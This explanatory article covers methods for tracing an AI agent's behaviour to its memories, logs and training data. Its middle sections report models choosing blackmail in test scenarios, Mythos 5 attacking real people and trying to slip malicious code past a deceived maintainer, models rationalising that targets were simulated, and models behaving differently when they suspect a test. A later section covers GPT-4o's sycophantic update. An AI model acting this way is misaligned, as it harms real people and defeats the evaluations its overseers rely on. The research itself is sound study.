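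The shop's effect of 0.57 divides in the same way. Removing Monday with Tuesday held fixed changes the rate by 0.3 if the friend wrote and by 0.2 if not, which averages 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.29. Monday's conversation also makes Tuesday's more likely by 0.7, and Tuesday's raises the rate by 0.4 when Monday's is absent, which contributes 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. (One could equally take the fixed part with Monday absent and the future part with it present, which gives 0.22 + 0.35. The ambiguity disappears for the very small changes that Rege uses.)

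Rege traces the idea to a 2013 paper on computational advertising by Léon Bottou and colleagues, who stressed that replaying logged data differs from changing a system and letting it and its later observations develop from there. Rege takes the formal tools from longitudinal causal inference, which studies treatments given over time. A doctor who sees how a patient responds to one drug may prescribe the next one differently, so a researcher studying the first drug has to decide whether to hold the later prescriptions fixed. The calculation of 0.75 and 0.18 above is a simple case of g-computation, a standard method from that field.

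### What a log can reveal about a different future

Rege proves that replaying logs, however many, cannot in general determine the future-data term. Even an investigator who knew the probability of every possible continuation under the original learner, and how the altered learner would end up after each one, could not calculate the effect of the intervention.

The proof uses a small example, which we can illustrate with a shop. A change of size ε in what the assistant learns on Monday alters its tone on Tuesday. Tuesday's customer complains with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γε)), where γ is the customer's sensitivity to tone. The final outcome is 1 if they complain and 0 otherwise.

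With the original tone, ε is 0 and the customer complains half the time, whatever the value of γ. Fixed-log replay finds no effect, because each log already fixes whether the customer complained. The effect under intervention is γ/4, which is 1, 0 or −1 when γ is 4, 0 or −4. All three kinds of customer would produce the same logs, because the logs contain reactions to only one tone and can't show how customers would react to another.

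An investigator can recover the effect of removing a conversation by reweighting the logs if she knows the assistant's update rule and the probability of each action, and if the assistant influences later events only through its recorded actions. Customers may respond to anything the assistant writes, as long as they would respond in the same way to the same words from the altered assistant. Suppose the original assistant paid a certain refund with probability 0.8 and asked the owner with probability 0.2, while the altered one would pay with probability 0.4 and ask with probability 0.6. A log in which the assistant paid then counts half as much, and a log in which it asked counts three times as much. For a longer log, she multiplies the probability ratios for all the later actions.

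The method also requires that the original learner could have taken every action the altered one might take. It fails if the learner's state affects later events by an unknown route. For example, the shop's software might use the model's internal confidence to decide which customers to send it. A changed model would then meet different customers even if it wrote the same replies.

Rege assumes that the probabilities of the original continuations are known. This is a further problem for a deployed agent, because the shop has a record of only one week. The weights can also become extreme. If the altered assistant were twice as likely as the original to write each of ten recorded replies, that log would get a weight of 1,024.

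### When the two answers have opposite signs

Fixed-log replay can get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size. Rege proves this with a learner that chooses repeatedly between two options, A and B, and each time receives either a reward of 1 or nothing. After a reward, the log-odds of choosing the same option again rise by

learning rate ÷ probability of the option chosen

Rewards for unlikely choices therefore have more influence. The figures below follow the proof in the paper's appendix, which uses a rewarded choice of the better option. The main text instead explains the reversal with a choice that earned nothing and so pushed the learner towards the better option, but under the paper's update rule a reward of zero leaves the learner unchanged.

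In this example, A always earns a reward and B earns one 95% of the time. The learner starts by choosing A with probability 0.25. It chooses A and receives a reward, and with a learning rate of (ln 3)/4, its probability of choosing A rises to 0.5. It then makes a second choice with a learning rate of 2, though the proof allows a range of values.

The next table shows the probability of each second event and the learner's final probability of choosing A, with and without learning from the first reward.

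| Second event | Probability with the first lesson | Probability without it | Final probability of A with the first lesson | Final probability of A without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rewarded | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| B, rewarded | 0.475 | 0.7125 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| B, no reward | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Under fixed-log replay, both averages use the probabilities with the first lesson. The final probability of A is 0.5121 with the lesson and 0.5165 without it, so the lesson seems to have made the learner slightly less likely to choose A (an effect of −0.004). This happens because a learner that is still unlikely to choose A reacts more strongly when A is rewarded and less strongly when B is.

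If the learner makes the second choice itself, the average without the lesson is only 0.275, and the effect is +0.237. The first reward makes the learner twice as likely to try A again, and a second reward for A makes it almost certain to choose A. Rege's own measures, which use very small changes in weight, give −0.012 and +0.246 for the same example.

The reversal depends on the large second learning rate. For the same kind of learner, Rege proves that the gap between the two effects is at most proportional to the square of the learning rate, provided that learning rates are small enough and neither option becomes too unlikely. The effects themselves are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so when the learning rate is small, the gap is small compared with the effects and fixed-log replay is a good approximation.

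The limit on the gap also grows with the square of the number of later rounds, so halving the learning rate while doubling the number of rounds leaves the limit unchanged. This may matter for a model like Cursor's, which can receive an update every five hours, because small steps alone don't guarantee accurate replay over months of updates. However, Rege's limit applies to a learner with two options, not to a language model.

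Rege also describes a compromise in which later data respond to the change for a set number of rounds and then follow the original learner's probabilities. The error is exactly the part of the future-data term that comes from the remaining rounds. An investigator could let only the next few conversations change, but she would need reason to think the effect on later ones was small.

### Who plays the customer?

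If Tuesday's conversation is allowed to change, the customers' messages may also have to change, and someone has to write them. The investigator will usually have a language model write them, because the real customers can't repeat Tuesday.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote too much alike, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people, and the simulators gave more favourable feedback.

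In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) worked with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the retail tasks from the same test. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were least realistic as stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. *MirrorBench* (2026) lists other common faults, including long-windedness, dropping the role and losing track of what the customer wanted.

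These studies measured how well agents complete tasks, but the investigator needs the difference between two versions of an agent. If a simulator's faults affect both versions equally, some of the error cancels. However, the future-data term depends on how customers react to a change in the assistant, and simulated customers who are polite to everyone may hardly react. In the shop example, suppose simulated friends wrote on Tuesday with probability 0.6 after Monday's conversation and 0.4 without it, instead of 0.9 and 0.2. The estimated effect would fall from 0.57 to 0.34, close to the 0.30 she gets by holding Tuesday fixed.

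She can repeat the re-runs with several simulators and see whether the effect changes. She can also check whether simulated customers behave after Monday's conversation as the real ones did, but the log has no real customers from a week without that conversation. A vendor with many shops could collect such data by leaving randomly chosen conversations out of its assistants' memories and recording what customers write afterwards. That would measure the average effect of remembering such conversations, but not what this shop's customers would have done that Tuesday.

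## Does an agent behave in a re-run as it did the first time?

Repeating a re-run thousands of times averages out chance, but the results can still mislead in two ways, even with realistic customers. The edit may give the agent a history it would never have had. The agent may also notice that its history looks wrong, or that someone is testing it, and act differently.

### Handwritten and resampled edits

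Suppose the investigator replaces the rule in Wednesday's note with "Always confirm refunds with the owner". The assistant might never have written that sentence. Researchers call text *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared the two kinds of edit in the reasoning that models write before they act. In their scenarios, a model reads a company's emails and may threaten to expose private information, either as blackmail or as whistleblowing. The researchers inserted sentences that could discourage this, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern, at the five most influential points in each piece of reasoning. They wrote some sentences by hand and took others from different models or from another run of the same model. For the on-policy version, they let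 the model continue from the chosen point many times and picked continuations with the intended meaning.

The off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models went on to blackmail or whistleblow. The resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The researchers also compared the text just before and just after each insertion, to see whether the model changed its plan immediately:

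| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones, but they hardly changed the final outcome. Models often ignored the handwritten sentences or soon overrode them. An investigator who looked only at the agent's next step would overestimate the edit's effect. Part of the gap between handwritten and resampled sentences may come from their content, since a sentence the model writes on the spot is likely to fit the situation better than a stock warning.

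The finding probably applies more to some memories than to others. An agent's context contains a lot of text that it did not write, such as customers' emails, and one more sentence by someone else would not be unusual there. Such a sentence in the agent's own notes is closer to what Macar and colleagues tested.

To edit Wednesday's note on-policy, the investigator can restore the assistant to its state on Wednesday evening, have it write the note many times and keep the drafts that leave out the rule about quick refunds. If the rule appears in 95% of drafts, she will need about 20 drafts for each one she can use. The drafts she keeps may differ from the original in other ways (perhaps they say more about the €100 limit), so she should test several.

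### Ideas that return and influences that stay

An agent can also restate an idea that was deleted. Macar and colleagues took 20 pieces of reasoning from each of four models, all ending in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. When they replaced a sentence, its idea often came back later in different words. They then resampled at that point, and repeated this until the idea no longer came back.

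Sentences about self-preservation stopped coming back after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them entirely hardly changed the outcome, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had larger effects. In a simpler test, which replaced each sentence once without checking whether the idea returned, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

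The shop's assistant could likewise relearn the lesson of a deleted note during the re-run, and the note would appear to have no effect. To catch this, the investigator has to read what the assistant writes in the edited runs as well as score the refunds.

The opposite can happen when she removes a memory halfway through a session. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. They selected 40 questions where the hint made the model choose the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they took a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then deleted the hint, kept the first part of the reasoning and let the model finish, 100 times from each point.

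The more of the old reasoning the researchers kept, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, suggesting that the hint had influenced many small choices. For example, the word "Wait", which often appears when a model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often with a hint. If an investigator deletes a memory but keeps reasoning that the agent wrote while it could still read that memory, some of the memory's influence remains, and her estimate of its effect will be too small.

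### Deleting a memory or drawing it again

Mahale's objection to outright removal, that it puts the system in an unusual state, comes from research on the internals of neural networks, where a researcher may switch off a component by replacing its signal with an average value. The network's behaviour afterwards may reveal little about what the component normally does. Mahale reports that conclusions about such components flipped in 73.2% of the pairs of analyses compared in a companion study. The analyses differed in seven choices, only one of which was the method of removal, so the figure doesn't show how much damage removal does by itself.

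Mahale instead redraws a step, so the replacement is always something the agent could have done. But if the assistant puts the rule about quick refunds in every draft of its note, redrawing never removes the rule, and the investigator has to delete or rewrite it herself.

Deletion also makes practical sense if the owner is thinking of deleting the note, because she wants to know how the assistant behaves without it, however unlikely it was to lack the note on Wednesday. A missing memory becomes strange only when other text refers to it, for instance when Thursday's record reads "paid at once, as noted yesterday".

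Mahale suggests a way to measure how implausible an altered history is. For the direct effect in the four-step chain, Mahale calculates how often the chain would have produced the pinned last step by itself, and reports the cases where redrawing changed the retrieval separately from those where it did not. A combined average would hide the problem, because it would be close to 50% however reliable the chain is. An investigator could do something similar with a language model by comparing the probability of the text after her edit with and without the edit. If the edit makes that text much less probable, that is a sign that the edited history no longer makes sense.

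### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that concludes the people and systems around it are simulated may do things it would avoid in real life, but it may be more careful than usual if it concludes that someone is checking its conduct.

In the example of the shop's note, the assistant gives unapproved refunds in 80% of runs with the note and 30% without it. If it suspects that its conduct is being tested in half of all the re-runs, and always asks the owner in those runs, the rates fall to 40% and 15%. The measured effect of the note then shrinks from 50 to 25 percentage points.

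The error is worse if the assistant suspects a test only in the edited runs. The refund rate then stays at 80% in the unedited runs and falls to 15% in the edited ones, so the note seems to have an effect of 65 percentage points. Even a memory with no influence would seem to have an effect of 40 points, because suspicion alone would lower the rate from 80% to 40%. The investigator can look for this by comparing how often the assistant mentions a test in each group. She can also make the same kind of edit to an irrelevant memory, such as one about inner tubes, and see whether the refund rate changes.

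In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured such suspicions for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. They ran eight models on 100 simulated security challenges and read the models' reasoning. In 89% of GPT-6 Astra's runs, the reasoning included a claim that the tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for the other six models.

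Claude Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the challenge was for, it identified the challenge as an alignment test 45% of the time. The true rate of suspicion during the task could be between these figures or outside them, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down, and asking about a task's purpose can prompt a new suspicion.

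### The July 2026 incident

The same researchers investigated a real case in which an agent's view of what was real may have mattered. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well AI agents could find protected data in a simulated computer network. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

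In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceive its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, faulty instructions made the challenge look impossible to complete without breaking the rules, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were sound.

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". It may have attacked because it thought they were characters in the exercise. If so, better information about them should have stopped it.

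### Telling the model that the target was real

To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues edited a summary of the agent's work. An agent normally writes such a summary when a long task fills its context, then continues from it, a process called compaction. The researchers made the summary when Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, and let the model continue from the edited version for up to 50 turns. Another language model simulated the tool results, so nothing reached the real internet.

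The researchers added between 0 and 16 clarifications to the summary, two at a time, with 25 runs at each level. One clarification was that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. Others were that the exercise did not authorise action against the maintainer and that the attack would have consequences for real people. At each level they also asked the model direct questions about the situation instead of letting it carry on.

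After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing or attempting a harmful action as continuing. When they also added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs.

With these sample sizes, the true rate after 16 clarifications could be as low as 86%, and the rate after the instruction could be anywhere from 3% to 31%. The gap is still far too large to be chance. The instruction's effect also shows that Mythos 5 was using the edited summary. It responded to an order in the summary but not to facts that made the same order unnecessary.

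The design limits what the re-runs can show about the original run. The edited summary still contained the agent's ranked list of next steps for the attack, and an agent that had known from the start that the maintainer was uninvolved might never have written such a list. In one of the three runs that continued despite the instruction, the model's reasoning addressed the contradictions in the summary. A more natural edit would supply the facts earlier in the run and have Mythos 5 write the summary itself.

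The second limitation is that the experiment had no unedited re-run. In every version, including the one with no clarifications, the researchers had replaced misleading words the model had written, such as "persona", with neutral ones. The experiment therefore can't show how much those words contributed to the attack.

The point at which a re-run starts also matters. Here, Mythos 5 had already acted against the maintainer. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an article about the two investigations, reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The same clarifications might have had more effect earlier in the run.

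### What the models said when asked

Järviniemi and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models. In 42% of 2,250 runs across ten models, the model continued the attack. In their main comparison of seven models, Opus 5.5 never did. The other six (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) all often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

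The gap between models' answers and their behaviour depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether an attack would do harm, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. A direct question also draws attention to the maintainer in a way the task does not. The models' reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. An answer is therefore weak evidence of what the model took into account while working. The researchers suggest that alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test this.

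Comparing the models with one another is harder because Mythos 5 continued from a summary of its own work, while the others continued from Mythos 5's summary. If another model's text influences a model less than its own does, as *Thought Branches* found, some of the other models may have dropped the attack more easily for that reason.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model, all of them for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. It sometimes argued that dates in 2026 proved the environment was artificial, although Mythos 5 only came into use in June 2026. In the runs with 16 clarifications, it also called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

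The maintainer really was simulated in the re-runs, and Mythos 5 might have been picking up signs of that. To check, Järviniemi and colleagues had Opus 5 judge the tool results in the 25 runs. Opus 5 found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. Only 9% of runs contained reasoning in which Mythos 5 considered whether its tools were simulated. Both checks make it less likely that Mythos 5 had recognised the simulation, though neither can detect a suspicion it did not write down.

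### Why did newer models attack less?

The 100 simulated challenges allow a fairer comparison, because every model began with a prewritten summary of failed attempts that were not its own. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it did not go through with an attack, the main explanation found in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
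|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

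A low attack rate can have causes other than restraint. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher. GPT-6 Astra's rate is hard to interpret because it usually stated that its tool results were fabricated.

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit better alignment, because the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. They think the same suspicion may partly explain Opus 5.5's good behaviour in the re-runs of the July incident. Training could still have helped, even if this suspicion explains much of the fall in attacks.

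One way to separate these explanations is to look only at runs where a newer model shows no sign of suspicion. Suppose Opus 5.5 did not mention a test in 100 of its 300 runs. With no attacks in those 100, its true attack rate in such runs would probably be below 4%, compared with 60% for Mythos 5 overall. That would favour training as the explanation, unless the model was suspicious without saying so.

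Anthropic uses interpretability tools to read a model's internal states and detect unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for the company's own behavioural tests. Awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. The choice could be a decision not to attack, or it could be something harmless.

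Changing a model's suspicion directly would give stronger evidence than sorting runs by it, because the scenarios that make a model suspicious may differ in other ways. Researchers could tell Mythos 5 that it is in an alignment test and see how far its rate falls below 60%. If it fell close to zero, awareness alone could account for a drop as large as the one in the newer models. Researchers could also make the newer models less suspicious, with more realistic simulations or by suppressing the internal signs of test awareness, and see whether the attacks return. Anthropic could also compare versions of one model from before and after the additional alignment training, at the same level of suspicion.

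Records of ordinary work would avoid most of the problem of models thinking they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that a model showed signs of this belief in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. But few ordinary tasks give an agent a reason to attack anyone, so researchers would need a very large number of records to see whether a newer model attacks less often.

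## How is a change in an agent's weights traced to particular inputs?

Re-running the shop's assistant with Wednesday's weights shows whether Thursday's training as a whole affected its behaviour. Finding the responsible conversations is harder, because one update combines the effects of thousands of conversations in the same weights.

### How use changes the weights

A vendor can fine-tune a model on logged conversations, which means training it to make the logged replies more probable. It can also use people's reactions as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model writes replies, the training software scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Cursor trains Composer with continuous reinforcement learning, which repeats this process with live users, and each updated model writes the replies for the next round.

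A logged conversation enters the training directly, but a thumbs-up may affect it only indirectly. Suppose a company trains a separate model to predict users' ratings and uses the predictions as a reward. One person's thumbs-up then affects replies in conversations that person never had. An investigator would have to trace a behaviour first to the rewards and then from the rewards to the ratings.

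### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy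 worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad increase. In its first statement, quoted in a post on its forum (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025), OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and reported no ablation of the combined update. It had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial, but such tests miss harm that appears only when changes are combined. OpenAI's pre-release tests also did not track sycophancy at the time, so a single change could have increased it without anyone noticing.

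The rollback supports attributing the changed behaviour to the update as a whole. To separate the effects of feedback, memory and fresher data, OpenAI would have had to train versions with different combinations of the three. Its claim about users' memories is easier to check, because OpenAI could run the same model with those memories switched on and off.

### The leave-one-out effect of a training input

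For a single training input, the leave-one-out effect is

change on removal = f(model trained without the input) − f(model trained with everything)

Here f is a measure of behaviour, such as the probability of an unapproved refund. A negative change means the input had raised that probability. Calculating the effect exactly takes a new training run for each input, so a vendor with 10,000 conversations would need 10,000 runs.

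An influence function estimates the change without retraining. Statisticians devised the method in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to modern machine learning in 2017. The derivation below follows *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) but uses a model with one weight, θ.

The model trains on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Its loss on a number z is (θ − z)², and training finds the θ with the lowest average loss, which is the mean, 4. Without the 10, the mean is 2, so the true change on removal is −2. The influence function estimates it as follows:

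1. The gradient of each loss is its slope, 2(θ − z). At θ = 4 the four gradients are 6, 4, 2 and −12. They add up to zero, which is why training stopped there.
2. The 10 contributes −12 ÷ 4 = −3 to the average slope. Removing it leaves a slope of +3, so θ = 4 no longer gives the lowest loss.
3. The curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as θ moves. For the average loss it is 2, so cancelling a slope of 3 takes a move of −3 ÷ 2 = −1.5.
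4. The estimate for the new θ is therefore 4 − 1.5 = 2.5.

In general,

change in the weights ≈ H⁻¹g ÷ N

where g is the gradient of the removed input's loss, H is the curvature and N is the number of inputs. In a real model, g has one entry for each weight, and H, called the Hessian, is a table with a row and a column for each weight. Multiplying the result by the gradient of f gives the estimated change in behaviour.

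The estimate is 2.5 instead of 2 because step 3 uses the curvature of all four losses, including the one that step 2 removed. The three remaining losses contribute a curvature of only 1.5, and 3 ÷ 1.5 gives the correct move of 2. The influence function measures the effect of making the 10 count slightly less and scales it up as if each further reduction had the same effect, but the effect grows as the 10 loses weight.

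For a mean, the estimated change is always (N − 1)/N of the true one, so with 1,000 inputs the error is 0.1%. The error is not guaranteed to be this small for neural networks, because the curvature of their loss changes as the weights move. The derivation also assumes that training reached a single best setting of the weights. Bae and colleagues consider this unrealistic for neural networks, because training usually stops before reaching a best setting and there may be many equally good ones. The formula also doesn't account for when the model saw an input. If a vendor trains on Monday's conversations and then on Thursday's, the formula treats the final weights as the best fit to both.

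Size is also an obstacle, because H would have a billion billion entries for a model with a billion weights. EK-FAC, a common approximation, handles each layer separately and approximates that layer's curvature using much smaller tables. TRAK instead compresses the gradients with random projections before comparing them.

### Following the training run

Other methods follow the steps of the training run, not just its end point. Suppose the one-weight model starts at 0 and sees one number at a time, and each step moves θ halfway to that number (a learning rate of 0.25). If the 10 comes first, θ goes to 5, 3, 2.5 and finally 2.75. Without that first step, θ would have ended at 2.125, so removing the 10 changes the final θ by −0.625. If the 10 comes last, θ ends at 6.06, and removing the 10 changes it by −3.94, more than six times as much.

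*TracIn*, from 2020, adds up the immediate effect of every step that used the input:

change on removal ≈ sum of learning rate × (gradient of f · gradient of the input's loss)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the input lowered f. In practice, investigators compute this at a few checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. TracIn does not account for how later training steps change an input's effect. It gives the right answer, −3.94, for the 10 in last place, but gives −5 for the 10 in first place. That is eight times too large, because each of the three later steps halves the effect.

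*Unrolling* includes the later steps. Each one multiplies the effect by 1 − learning rate × curvature, which here is 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. After three later steps, the effect is −5 × 0.5³ = −0.625, which is the true change. In a large model, each step's factor is a table as big as the Hessian. According to Bae and colleagues, exact unrolling had been applied by 2024 only to models with up to about 300,000 weights.

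SOURCE divides the training run into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each, so it needs only a few checkpoints (six in the experiments). It can also handle training in several stages, such as a series of nightly updates. The experiments used models with up to 120 million weights.

These older methods were poor at estimating the effect of single inputs. *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine algorithms, including TracIn and TRAK but not SOURCE. On neural networks, all nine did about as well as chance at predicting leave-one-out effects.

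*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence function exactly, even for large models. It starts with the gradient of f at the end of training and works backwards, reloading or recomputing the model's state at each step and adding up each input's effect on f. It fixes the order of the data and the starting weights, so the result applies to one particular model rather than the average model that the same data would produce.

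A test of MAGIC removed a random 1% of the data used to fine-tune a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, retrained the model, and repeated this with other random selections. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as more data was removed, up to 20%. MAGIC finds the exact slope but still extends it in a straight line, so if 10 were removed from 1, 2, 3 and 10, it would also predict a mean of 2.5, when the true mean is 2.

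MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the original training for each behaviour measured. It also requires a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, so many standard procedures need adjusting first.

In 2026, researchers turned to errors in these calculations. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use fixed-log replay to ask what would happen if one input were missing from one step of one recorded run. They point out that existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, although developers train almost all modern models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients, so removing an input also changes the size and direction of later steps.

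Correcting for this raised the rank correlation between estimated and true effects from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with a billion weights, trained at a low learning rate. At a rate twelve times higher, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28. In tests on smaller models, errors also grew with the number of training steps after the input, so the shop's vendor should expect a better estimate for a conversation from the latest update than for one from months ago.

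### When the agent wrote its own training data

In reinforcement learning, removing one reply also changes the replies that the model writes in later rounds, an effect that Rege's future-data term captures.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by looking at one round at a time. Within a round, the agent has already collected its data, so a change in the weights can't affect that data. The method applies TracIn to the round's update to score each record's influence on either the probability of a chosen action or an estimate of the agent's future reward.

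With the first target, they traced how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were ones where slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, whatever the traffic situation. Later, the most influential were ones where the car was close behind another, which suggests the agent had begun to take context into account.

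The researchers used the second target to build a filter. In each round, the agent collects data and the software scores every record. It discards some or all of the records that appear to lower future reward, and the agent trains on the rest. Across several games and simulated control tasks, the filtered agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. The most harmful records tended to be those in which the training software had rated an action wrongly, for example by crediting the agent for moving away from its goal. When the researchers trained a language model with 2.7 billion weights to be less toxic, the filter discarded about half the data and cut the total running time by about three quarters.

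Discarding records at random did significantly worse than ordinary training, so the scores contain useful information. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a score has no clear counterfactual meaning. It doesn't estimate what the finished agent would have been like without the record.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how removing a record affects later rounds of training. The removal alters later updates (the optimization effect) and the new data that the changed agent would collect (the sampling effect). Including these later effects can change whether a record appears helpful or harmful. In a simulated moon landing, some records that helped to steady the craft looked harmful within their own round but improved the agent in the long run.

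They tested the method on two simulated walking robots over two rounds of training, and collected new data for each retrained agent. These are the rank correlations between predicted and actual effects:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| Optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| Optimization and sampling effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Adding the sampling effect made almost no difference. This is encouraging for anyone who has only recorded data, but two rounds give an agent's new data little time to change what it learns. The correlations are also so low that other errors could hide a real sampling effect. Liu and colleagues say the effect may be larger in other settings. A shop is plausibly one, since its customers can react to a refund by telling their friends.

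Their filter scores up to five rounds together, removes the most harmful records, and trains again on the remaining recorded data. On average, it needed 42.8% less data than ordinary training to reach the same performance. In the toxicity test, it was more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as the one-round filter.

Finding the source of a particular behaviour is harder than improving an agent. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution by training a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The model first saw ten examples of the pairing. Early in reinforcement learning, it then received a bonus for some of the replies that contained QZXBT. A good attribution method should pick out these replies. In an earlier, similar experiment, removing the replies that earned the bonus and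 retraining had weakened the habit, while removing random replies had not.

Among the training steps in which the model had learned anything, no method was noticeably better than chance at finding the replies that had earned the bonus. Across all steps, about 40% of the replies the methods ranked highest had earned it, compared with about 9% by chance, but ranking the steps by the size of their gradients, with no reference to the habit, did about as well. The training method compares several replies to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when all of them earn the same reward. The bonus made the rewards unequal and so produced large gradients.

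One reason is that these scores gave every reply in a step the same gradient. When Nautiyal scored replies separately, the results varied between training runs and even between two sets of replies from the same model. Fluency was another confounding factor, because most replies contained QZXBT by then and those without it were unusual. The probability the model assigned to each reply identified the habit at least as well as the gradients did.

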